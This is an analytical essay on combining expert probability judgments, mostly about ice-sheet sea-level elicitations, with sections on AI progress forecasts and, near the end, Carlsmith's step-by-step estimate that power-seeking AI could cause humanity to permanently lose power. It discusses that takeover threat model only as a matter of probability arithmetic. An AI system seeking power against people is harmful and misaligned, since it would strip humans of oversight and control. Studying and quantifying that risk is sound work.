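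In both fields the specialists expected more progress than the generalists, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on hydrogen. People who work on a technology may tend to expect more progress from it, and that tendency may have little to do with forecasting skill. During a boom, a test with only AI questions would reward anyone who shared it. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts (scored on their own subjects) were almost equally accurate, and the best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

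The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. If that is right, weighting participants by accuracy, the ice-sheet scientists' main way of improving their estimates, would have no predictable effect on the group's estimate of extinction risk.

That conclusion is limited by the 38 questions, which measure skill only roughly. Many concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, and individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Luck must account for much of the difference between participants. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero among 169 people. The tournament results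 make a strong link unlikely, but they could easily have missed a modest one.

### A panel with regular deadlines

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions to the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a starting panel of roughly 340 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth set of questions was the first to repeat one from the first set, which lets researchers see how the same people change their minds. ESPAI recruits afresh for each survey, so it can compare only groups.

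Most of the panel's questions are about what a measurable number will be by a certain date, which makes them more like the seed questions put to glaciologists than ESPAI's milestones are. The table shows some forecasts from Todd, Kai Williams and Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that outcomes had already passed by late 2026.

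| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
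| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Another Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026 | 10% chance (superforecasters) | Riemann hypothesis proved in November |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most other panel members but still underestimated its progress. Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

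The errors are all forecasts that were too low, partly because Todd and Williams were writing before the deadlines. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for December can be shown to be too low as early as April, but can't be shown to be too high until December. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. This timing bias can't explain the programming result, where the score at the end of 2025 was nearly four times what the median expert expected for 2026, but a fair count of right and wrong forecasts has to wait for the deadlines.

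A surprising event also doesn't always mean that a forecast was wrong. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened in 2026, 14 years before the deadline, but someone who gives 60% for a 15-year period should expect some events to come early. A single event could be strong evidence against such a forecast only if the expert had also given a very low probability for 2026.

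According to Todd, most of the forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment, which matter more to most people than benchmark scores.

### From speed to catastrophe

Whether experts who underestimated AI progress probably underestimated the danger too depends on the question they answered. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by a certain date is the chance that advanced AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe by that date if it does exist. An error about speed directly affects the first factor. Someone who raises the chance of advanced AI by 2030 from 2% to 10%, and changes nothing else, should multiply the risk for 2030 by five. For 2100, the first factor starts higher and has less room to rise. Raising it from 80% to 95% increases the risk by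 less than a fifth. ESPAI's long-run question takes the existence of advanced AI as given, so the first factor does not apply.

The second factor may also depend on speed. If advanced AI arrives sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it and governments have less time to write rules, which is a good reason to think the risk is higher. But a forecaster can accept that and still believe the danger is small, because the main disagreement is about how hard the systems will be to control rather than when they will arrive.

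There is one attempt to quantify how AI capabilities affect catastrophic risk, though its forecasters are themselves AI models. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models estimated a 0.47% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. When each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. Nobody can check these figures yet. AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that we don't yet know how far that success extends to other kinds of question. Still, a moderate increase in estimated risk seems about right when capabilities are assumed to be moderately higher than expected.

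The surprises of the past year did not lead human experts to very high estimates. In May and June 2026, members of the institute's panel answered a similar question about an AI-caused catastrophe, giving probabilities of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They may not have fully grasped how fast AI was advancing, and the autumn's proofs had not yet appeared. Or they may think that skill at mathematics and programming is a poor indicator of danger.

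People now argue openly about that second view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. Williams suggests instead that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. The economic forecasts give Williams's view some support, since forecasters misjudged what AI could do but correctly predicted that its effects on jobs and output would be small so far. But an economy changes slowly because firms and workers have to adapt, and a catastrophe might not depend on that adaptation.

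In the persuasion tournament, the group that came closer on AI progress also gave the higher estimate of extinction risk, 3% compared with 0.38%. This does not show that 3% is the better estimate, because it is a single comparison between two groups that differ in many ways, and the link did not hold among individuals.

In the tournament, how often outcomes judged unlikely happened depended on the subject. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-level Olympiad result by 2025, and it happened. On the questions about rare events, the unlikely outcomes generally did not happen, which is one reason the rule that assumed no change did so well. Extinction caused by AI belongs to both groups of questions, since it would require both a great advance in AI and an unprecedented disaster. Forecasters have much more reason to raise a very low estimate if they think of it mainly as an advance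 in AI than if they think of it mainly as a disaster.

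## Combining many answers into one

After scoring their experts, the organisers of the 2018 ice-sheet study still had eight people with different views of each ice sheet. A planner needs one distribution, so someone has to choose a rule for combining their views. AI Impacts has the same problem with up to 2,778 respondents. Common rules tend to give similar answers when experts broadly agree and very different ones when they don't, especially in the tail.

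### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

A linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. For any height x, the analyst takes the probability Fᵢ(x) that expert i gives to a rise of less than x, and calculates

F(x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. It is like picking an expert at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then drawing a value from that expert's distribution.

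Quantile averaging is simpler. The analyst averages the experts' 5% values to get a pooled 5% value, then does the same with their medians and 95% values. Another simple rule is to take the middle answer at each quantile instead of the average.

Suppose expert A thinks sea level will rise by 0 to 20 cm, expert B thinks it will rise by 100 to 200 cm, and each considers every value in their own range equally likely. The table shows the combined estimate under each of the two averaging rules when both experts have equal weight.

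| | 5% value, cm | Median, cm | 95% value, cm | Chance of more than 150 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 10 | 19 | 0% |
| Expert B | 105 | 150 | 195 | 50% |
| Quantile average | 53 | 80 | 107 | 0% |
| Linear pool | 2 | anywhere from 20 to 100 | 190 | 25% |

The linear pool takes half its probability from each expert. Its 5th percentile is A's 10th, at 2 cm, and its 95th percentile is B's 90th, at 190 cm. Quantile averaging produces a flat distribution from 50 to 110 cm. It puts five-sixths of the probability between 50 and 100 cm, a range that both experts rule out, and none above 110 cm, although B gives such a rise a 90% chance.

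Both rules give a mean of 80 cm, but the standard deviation is 73 cm for the linear pool and 17 cm for the quantile average. The linear pool treats disagreement between experts as uncertainty about sea level, whereas quantile averaging mostly removes it. When experts nearly agree, the two rules give similar results. For example, if B's range were 2 to 22 cm, both would give a 90% interval of 2 to 20 cm.

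Taking the middle expert's answer can shrink the tail even more. If a third expert, C, gives a range of 10 to 40 cm, the three 95% values are 19, 38.5 and 195 cm. The middle value is 38.5 cm, the average is 84 cm, and the equal-weight linear pool gives 185 cm. The middle value would still be 38.5 cm if B's 95% value were 20 metres.

The linear pool has its own weakness when experts are far apart. If A has 94% of the weight and B has 6%, the pooled 95% value is 117 cm. If A has 96%, that value drops to just under 20 cm. A planner should not rely on a number that changes so much with a small shift in the weights.

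### A dispute over 84 centimetres

The first ice-sheet elicitation, by Bamber and Aspinall, put the 95th percentile of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise between 2010 and 2100 at 84 cm. De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reanalysed the same experts' answers in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* and got a lower 95th percentile, 53 cm, but a higher median, 35 cm instead of 29 cm.

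One of their objections was that the 84 cm depended on choices the experts had not made. The experts had estimated how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100, in millimetres a year. To turn those rates into a total for the century, Bamber and Aspinall had to fit a curve to each ice sheet's three quantiles, assume how the ice sheets vary together, and assume that the rates rise in a straight line from 2010.

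The curve was a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, shifted by a constant so that it could include negative values. The constant sets the lowest possible value, but it affects the upper tail most because of the lognormal's shape. The 95th percentile of the total rose to 117 cm when de Vries and van de Wal chose constants that made each curve pass exactly through the three quantiles, and fell to 70 cm when they used −3 mm a year for every ice sheet.

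They also objected that a single pooled figure hid how much the experts disagreed, especially about the upper limits for Antarctica. Their alternative weighted all the experts equally. They fitted a distribution to the experts' answers at each quantile. They then drew a random set of quantiles from these distributions, calculated the total for the century, and repeated this 10,000 times. This produced a range of possible 95th percentiles with a median of 53 cm, half of them between 38 and 77 cm.

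Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that this was an unorthodox way of averaging quantiles. They proved that the averaged distribution's density is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities at matching quantiles. In the example of A and B, the densities are 1/20 and 1/100 per centimetre and their harmonic mean is 1/60, so the averaged distribution is 60 cm wide. A harmonic mean lies close to the smallest of its numbers, so Bamber and colleagues concluded that wherever one expert gives little probability, the average tends to be low too. That doesn't follow, because the formula compares the experts at the same quantile, not at the same sea level. A and B both give no probability to the range between 50 and 100 cm, but the averaged distribution has most of its probability there.

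Their evidence from real panels is more convincing. They applied quantile averaging to the seed questions of 33 expert panels, and the p-value for its statistical accuracy was below 0.05 in 18 panels and below 0.001 in nine. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the equal-weight linear pool's p-values for the same 33 panels, and only one was below 0.05. The comparison is fair because both rules weight experts equally and neither is fitted to the seed questions. Quantile averaging usually produces ranges that are too narrow.

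Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke also corrected De Vries and van de Wal's statement that the weights drew on the experts' ratings of their own expertise. The questionnaire had asked for such ratings, but the analysts had not used them. In the same commentary, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke explained that if experts split into two camps with ranges that don't overlap, as A and B do, analysts would normally go back and ask them why. That had not happened in this panel.

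De Vries and van de Wal (2016), in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, conceded that "consensus distribution" had been a poor name for their result, but held to their main objections. They pointed out that only five of the 13 experts had more than negligible weight, and asked how few people can still speak for "the experts". They also could not reproduce the published equal-weight figures, which they took to be simple averages of the experts' answers. This is probably because Bamber and Aspinall had used a linear pool, whose quantiles generally differ from the averages of the experts' quantiles.

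Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke have the better case on pooling. The 53 cm figure is a typical expert's 95th percentile, which differs from the rise that has a 5% chance of being exceeded once the experts' disagreement counts as uncertainty. But de Vries and van de Wal were right that the 84 cm figure was fragile, since the same answers and weights could yield anything from 70 to 117 cm. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke accept in their commentary that other curves are possible. The 2018 organisers avoided much of the problem by asking for the total rise by each date, and by spreading probability evenly between an expert's stated values instead of fitting a lognormal.

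### How much the weights changed the estimates

Giving all the experts equal weight can produce a higher tail estimate than weighting them by performance. Bamber and colleagues describe a follow-up to the first elicitation, in which nine experts considered 3 °C of warming by 2100. With equal weights in a linear pool, the 95th percentile was 1,120 mm. With performance weighting, which left only two experts, it was 719 mm, and the median fell from 581 to 307 mm. The analysts calculated these figures as if the ice-sheet processes were independent. When they included the experts' judgments of how the processes vary together, the performance-weighted 95th percentile rose to 785 mm.

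In 2018 the weights mattered much less. Among the eight experts who passed the cutoff, equal weights gave a 95th percentile of 179 cm for 2100 at +5 °C and performance weights gave 170 cm. (The published figure of 178 cm adds the ice loss already under way in 2000–2010.) The gap was wider for 2200, with 8.4 metres from equal weights and 7.4 metres from performance weights. But performance weighting raised the 95th percentile for Greenland in 2100 from 80 to 93 cm, because some of the best-scoring experts were more worried about Greenland than their colleagues.

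Excluding experts had a larger effect than weighting those who remained. This is easiest to see in the means, which don't depend on how the processes vary together. For 2100 at +5 °C, the mean was 86 cm with all 20 experts weighted equally. Removing the 12 who scored below the cutoff lowered it to 63 cm, and weighting the other eight by their scores lowered it only a little more, to 59 cm.

The excluded experts therefore expected more sea-level rise on average than those who stayed, and excluding them lowered the estimate by about a quarter. That reduction is justified only if poor scores on recent measurements are a sign of poor judgment about 2100.

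### Tests of performance weighting

In 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, carried out between 2006 and early 2015, performance weighting beat equal weighting on the seed questions used to set the weights. This test favors performance weighting because the weights were fitted to the same answers. Colson and Cooke therefore also cross-validated the weights. They set them using 80% of a study's seed questions, scored both methods on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split.

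Each pool was judged by the Classical Model's combined score. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it scoring higher in 26 or more would be about one in a thousand.

Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting because it was more informative. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted pools had about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy of the equal-weight pools but about twice the informativeness. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the test to 49 studies and found the same pattern. Performance weighting did better in 42 of them, even though its statistical accuracy was lower, with a mean p-value of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting.

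Narrower ranges with slightly less accuracy are a good trade for someone who mainly needs the middle of the distribution, but may be a bad one for someone building a sea wall, because the combined index can favour an overconfident pool. A study with ten seed questions leaves only two for the test, which is too few to measure calibration well. A pool whose 90% ranges miss the truth 27% of the time would still, on average, get about three-quarters of the p-value of a perfectly calibrated pool. If it were also twice as informative, its combined score would be much higher than the calibrated pool's. This does not prove that performance-weighted pools are that overconfident, but the index could not rule it out.

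The results for ice sheets are less encouraging than the overall record. In the earlier ice-sheet panel, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting, with an index 0.88 times as high. For the 2018 panel, Cooke and colleagues found that the weights depended heavily on which seeds they used. Across the 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 seeds, eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 1. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. The published estimate is probably more stable, because it used a fixed cutoff and eight experts, while their test chose the best-scoring cutoff each time.

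There is better evidence that experts differ in skill. For each of the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times, creating artificial experts whose answers came from many people. If good scores were mostly luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. An expert who does well on some seed questions therefore tends to do well on others from the same study, which supports removing the worst performers.

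Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to ask whether performance weighting works outside the questions that set the weights. In 2008 he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the combined answer on the question he had removed. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If the methods were equally good, it would do better in nine or more about 21% of the time.

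Cooke (2013) replied in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. The two experts predict the record equally well, so they get equal weight and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, heads are ahead by one, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives heads 68%. The analyst then tests this pool on the removed tail, to which it gives only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over ten tosses, each tested this way, the performance-weighted pool gives the results a probability about 87 times lower than the equal-weight pool does.

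Cooke is right about the bias, because each removal raises the weight of whoever judged the missing question badly. But the two experts are equally good, so the four-to-one weight ratio is due entirely to chance. If the analyst used those weights for ten new tosses and five came up heads, the pool would give the results half the probability that equal weighting would. Clemen's test overstates the harm from unstable weights, but a small set of seed questions will produce unstable weights in practice too.

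Cooke also cites a larger test by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, who split the seed questions in every possible way and found that performance weighting did better in 45 of 62 studies. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of the more recent cross-validation papers, so a test by its critics on the same data would be useful. Performance weighting probably gives better all-round distributions, but no one has shown that it gives better 95th percentiles. For the tail, an equal-weight linear pool of the experts who pass a lenient cutoff is at least as easy to defend.

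### Publishing the answers without pooling them

Some climate researchers have chosen not to combine their experts' answers. Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*, interviewed 16 American climate scientists and published each one's distributions separately. One scientist expected far less warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide than the others, and was very sure of it. Readers could see that this was a scientific dispute, whereas in a pooled distribution it would have looked like a slightly fatter lower tail.

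*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler et al., 2009) let 43 scientists answer with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The questions covered five large changes, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the collapse of the West Antarctic one. The researchers used the ranges to calculate a cautious minimum for the chance of triggering at least one of the five. It is 16% if the world warms by 2 to 4 °C above its level in 2000, and 56% if it warms by more than 4 °C. A minimum can be enough for a decision, because a government that would act on a 16% risk does not need to know whether the true figure is 20% or 60%.

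Experts A and B illustrate the case against pooling. Their average of 80 cm is a rise neither thinks possible. A wall built for it will be at least 60 cm too high if A is right and at least 20 cm too low if B is right. A planner who sees both distributions may instead build a low wall on foundations that can carry a higher one, and pay for research into which expert is right.

The usual argument for combining experts' answers is that planners have to decide in the end, and will weigh the experts in their heads if analysts don't do it openly. The linear pool is useful here because, unlike quantile averaging, it makes the expected cost of any plan equal to the weighted average of the expected costs under each expert's distribution. This is the same result a planner would get by working through the experts one by one and trusting them in those proportions.

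Analysts can also report both the individual answers and the pooled result. Bamber and colleagues plotted the eight experts' separate ranges for 2300 next to the pooled ones. For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues published a chart of 800 individual answers about the long-run effects of advanced AI and put the anonymised data online. Yet people nearly always quote the pooled figures from both projects.

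### Means for dates, medians for extinction

AI Impacts pools its respondents' dates and extinction estimates differently. For dates, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points and take the mean of the curves. This is a linear pool with equal weights. The glaciologists also used a linear pool, but weighted experts by their scores.

A gamma distribution starts at zero and has a long right tail. Its two adjustable parameters generally can't match three points exactly, so the fitted curve departs somewhat from the respondent's answers. The cumulative probability also eventually approaches 100% on every gamma curve. If a respondent thinks that machines may never outperform people at every task, the fitted curve represents that doubt as a late date. The analysts, rather than the respondents, chose this shape, as with the lognormal in the first ice-sheet study.

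The pooled curve does not show how much the respondents' answers differed. The 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 could mean that everyone gave it 10%, or that one person in ten was certain and the rest ruled it out. The confidence band around the curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues caution that it narrowed because more people answered, which makes the average more precise, and not because respondents had come to agree.

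For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, the equal-weight linear pool is the mean of the answers, but AI Impacts emphasises the median. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%.

The median describes a typical respondent's opinion well, and one extreme answer can't distort it. If the person who said 50% had said 90%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would rise to 21.2%. This stability helps a journalist who wants to report what AI researchers think.

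A government that trusted the five researchers equally and wanted to estimate the expected harm should use the mean, 13.2%. This gives the average of the five researchers' expected death tolls, while using 5% would understate that average by a factor of 2.6. However, 10 of the 13.2 percentage points come from one person, who answered 50%. That person may have thought hard about the danger, or may have written 50% to mean "no idea".

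Seed questions would be especially valuable here. If the person who said 50% scored badly on them and their weight fell from 20% to 5%, with the others sharing the rest equally, the pooled probability would fall from 13.2% to 6.3%. Without scores, the median is a reasonable safeguard against careless answers, but it also removes most of the influence of careful answers. Cooke and colleagues discourage quantifying uncertainty by sending questionnaires to large groups of experts.

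Another option, which Colson and Cooke also discuss, is geometric pooling. For a yes-or-no event with equal weights, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds. In the example, the single answer of 0% would make the result zero. If that person had said 0.1%, the result would be 3.5%, and if they had said one in a million, it would be 0.9%. The result depends heavily on how small the smallest answers are. People seem to be bad at judging very small probabilities, since members of the public gave hugely different answers in percentages and in odds.

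The choice of summary also affects how much a survey's results seem to change over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, so someone who followed only the median would have missed a real drop in concern. The median has therefore stayed steady since 2016 at least partly because so many people chose exactly 5%.

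ESPAI's 5% is the median of the experts' answers, so it isn't affected by how far the highest answers lie above it. That makes it more like de Vries and van de Wal's 53 cm than the published sea-level tail. If AI Impacts pooled extinction estimates the way it pools dates, its figure for the general version of the question would be 16.2%, the mean that Kauk calculated, which is more than three times the 5% people usually quote.

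## Adding up the parts when extremes occur together

Planners need the total rise in sea level, which means adding the three ice sheets together. For 2300 in the +5 °C scenario, the weighted experts' 95th percentile is 332 cm for Greenland, 378 cm for West Antarctica and 498 cm for East Antarctica. These add up to 1,208 cm, but Bamber and colleagues put the 95th percentile of the total at 966 cm. If the three ice sheets behaved independently, it would be 823 cm. (These figures leave out the ice loss already under way, which brings the published total to 988 cm.)

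### Why percentiles do not add

The three ice sheets' mean contributions are 113, 111 and 63 cm, so the mean of the total is their sum, 287 cm. Percentiles generally can't be added this way, because the ice sheets may exceed their 95th percentiles in different futures.

If losses from the three ice sheets always exceeded their 95th percentiles together, the total would exceed 1,208 cm exactly when they did, and 1,208 cm would be its 95th percentile. If the losses were independent, the chance of all three exceeding their 95th percentiles together would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The total could still pass 1,208 cm in other ways, such as through a very large loss from East Antarctica alone, but the chance would be far below 5%. The experts' answers put the total a little over a third of the way from independence to perfect dependence.

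The same arithmetic affects the comparison with the IPCC's 2013 report. Bamber and colleagues got the IPCC's 35 cm by adding the upper limits of its components, which assumes they are perfectly dependent. Weaker dependence would give a lower figure, so the gap between the IPCC's figure and the experts' 94 cm is, if anything, understated.

Weak links matter more when there are many parts. If n quantities each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is

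σ √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The standard deviation of the sum of 500 equally uncertain quantities is about ten times as large when each pair has a correlation of 0.2 as when they are uncorrelated. The briefing note for the 2018 workshops used this example because ice sheets drain through hundreds of glaciers. A shared influence that is hard to detect by comparing any two glaciers can account for most of the uncertainty in the total.

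### Asking about joint extremes

A correlation describes how two quantities vary together on average, so it may reveal little about tail dependence, the tendency of one quantity to be extreme when another is. The briefing note gives the example of two Greenland glaciers, Jakobshavn in the west and Petermann, more than 1,200 km to the north. In ordinary conditions each responds to its local weather, so their ice losses may be almost unrelated. But a very large loss at Jakobshavn would suggest large-scale warming, which would probably affect Petermann too.

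The organisers asked experts two questions about each pair of processes. For Greenland's discharge and run-off, the first was, in effect, how likely run-off is to be above the expert's median if discharge turns out to be above its median. The second replaced the medians with the 95th percentiles. An expert who thought the two processes were unrelated would answer 50% and 5%.

Experts could reply in numbers or words, and the analysts translated the words into probabilities. "Positive" meant 70% for the medians and 50% for the 95th percentiles, while "weak positive" meant 60% and 30%. So when an expert described a link between extremes as weak, the analysts assigned it a probability of 30%, six times the 5% expected under independence. Some of the measured tail dependence may therefore come from the way the analysts converted words into numbers.

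Three processes on three ice sheets make 36 possible pairs. To reduce the experts' workload, the organisers cut these to ten, plus three links between ice sheets that concerned only discharge. They asked how the processes would be linked in 2100 at +5 °C, then applied the answers to every other date and to the cooler scenario. The 966 cm estimate for 2300 therefore depends on judgments about 2100.

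### What a copula does

To calculate a total, the analysts needed a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values. They built it from the experts' distributions for each process and a copula, a mathematical rule for how likely different combinations of percentile ranks are. If 1,000 possible futures were ranked once by Greenland's run-off and again by its discharge, the copula would determine how often a future near the top of one list was also near the top of the other. It doesn't change the distribution of either process.

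If C(p, p) is the probability that both quantities fall below their p-quantiles, the chance that one exceeds its p-quantile when the other does is

(1 − 2p + C(p, p)) / (1 − p)

Under independence C(p, p) is p², and the formula gives 1 − p, or 5% at the 95th percentile.

The usual choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution. Unless the correlation is perfect, this dependence fades further out in the tail. The Gumbel copula keeps the dependence between high extremes. The table compares a Gaussian and a Gumbel copula that match at the medians. Kurowicka and colleagues give the values for the first two rows, and the third row follows from the formulas.

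| Both quantities exceed their | Independent | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| median | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 31% | 50% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 19% | 48% |

Each entry is the chance that the second quantity passes the threshold given that the first has. Questions about the medians alone would not distinguish the two copulas, but at the 99th percentile one makes a joint extreme two and a half times as likely as the other. Popular spreadsheet tools for risk analysis impose the Gaussian copula. Bamber and colleagues avoided these tools because the follow-up to the first ice-sheet study had suggested that tail dependence could be significant. In that follow-up, dependence added 66 mm to the 95th percentile, of which 36 mm came from the experts' answers about extremes.

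### The 2024 reanalysis

In 2024, Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke modelled the dependence in the 2018 answers in more detail. They built a separate joint distribution for each of the eight weighted experts, calculated each expert's total, and then pooled the totals. The table shows the resulting estimates of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 at +5 °C, in millimetres and excluding the existing ice loss.

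| Model | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent processes | 15 | 483 | 589 | 1,484 |
| Elicited dependence | 0 | 436 | 587 | 1,654 |

Dependence leaves the mean almost unchanged, as it should, but widens the distribution. The 95th percentile rises by 17 cm, or 11%. The median falls, so someone who planned for the median would conclude that dependence made the problem slightly smaller.

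Kurowicka and colleagues also report that dependence raises the chance of more than 2,000 mm from 1% to 4.8%. That is hard to reconcile with the table, which has 5% of the probability above 1,654 mm. Only 0.2% would be left for the 346 mm in between. They also report a 1% chance of exceeding about 2,600 mm, and a smooth curve from 5% at 1,654 mm to 1% at 2,600 mm passes 2,000 mm at roughly 3%. The 95th percentile of 1,654 mm is probably more reliable than the 4.8%, because the 2019 analysis of the same answers gave a similar value, 1,700 mm. Even 3% would be three times the chance under independence, so dependence matters much more for the rarest outcomes than the 11% suggests.

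Each ice sheet's share of the sea-level rise also changes in the extreme cases. In the 2019 results for +5 °C, the average rise by 2100 is 67 cm, of which Greenland supplies about half and East Antarctica only 6 cm. In the worst tenth of futures, the average rise is 194 cm, of which West Antarctica supplies 95 cm, Greenland 60 cm and East Antarctica 39 cm. Bamber and colleagues attribute this partly to the long tails of the Antarctic distributions and partly to the links between processes.

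Dependence doesn't always raise the total. Snowfall lowers sea level, so if heavy snowfall tends to accompany heavy ice loss, the two partly cancel out. Taking dependence into account raised the 95th percentile for seven of the eight experts, but not for expert 8. Experts also still disagreed widely. The two with the most weight, experts 3 and 14, expected average rises of 78.9 and 43.1 cm, a gap about twice the 17 cm that dependence adds to the pooled 95th percentile.

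For some experts, none of the five copula families that Kurowicka and colleagues considered could reproduce the answers. Expert 27 thought Greenland's run-off and accumulation were unrelated in ordinary conditions but strongly linked at the extremes, and that discharge was strongly linked to both throughout. The copulas could give a chance of at most 30% for the link between run-off and accumulation at the extremes. The expert had also put the chance of extreme run-off, given extreme discharge, at 70%, but the closest the model could get was 47%.

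Arithmetic explains part of this conflict. Suppose extreme discharge brings extreme accumulation 70% of the time, while extreme accumulation and extreme run-off coincide only 30% of the time. When discharge is extreme, run-off can then be extreme in all of the 30% of cases without extreme accumulation and in at most another 30% with it. The total is 60%, so no joint distribution could reach 70%. However, the 30% limit came from the available copulas, so the expert's beliefs may have been consistent but impossible for the model to represent.

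### Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

Dependence causes a similar problem when someone estimates the risk from AI by breaking it into steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires two events, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If the second has a 50% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 5%. The 50% is a conditional probability, like the one a glaciologist gives for run-off when discharge is extreme.

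The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The estimate covers AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and the estimate covers the period up to 2070.

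| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
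| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith considered the result of about 5% unstable. Using low guesses for every step and then high guesses for every step gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Like adding the ice sheets' 95th percentiles, this assumes that all the guesses are wrong in the same direction. Sampling the steps at random narrowed the range, but Carlsmith warned that this missed some of the correlations between steps.

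In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Small changes to them would be enough to double the total, such as raising the first five probabilities to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46%. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, had called the original 5% "much too low".

### Do long chains make risks look small?

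In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps tend to end up with too low a number. His main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave 74%.

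Yudkowsky identifies several causes. People forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, which matters more as the chain gets longer. If an event has a 90% chance and someone divides it into ten steps, the steps' probabilities must average about 99%. A person who never goes above 90% for any step will get at most 35% for the whole event.

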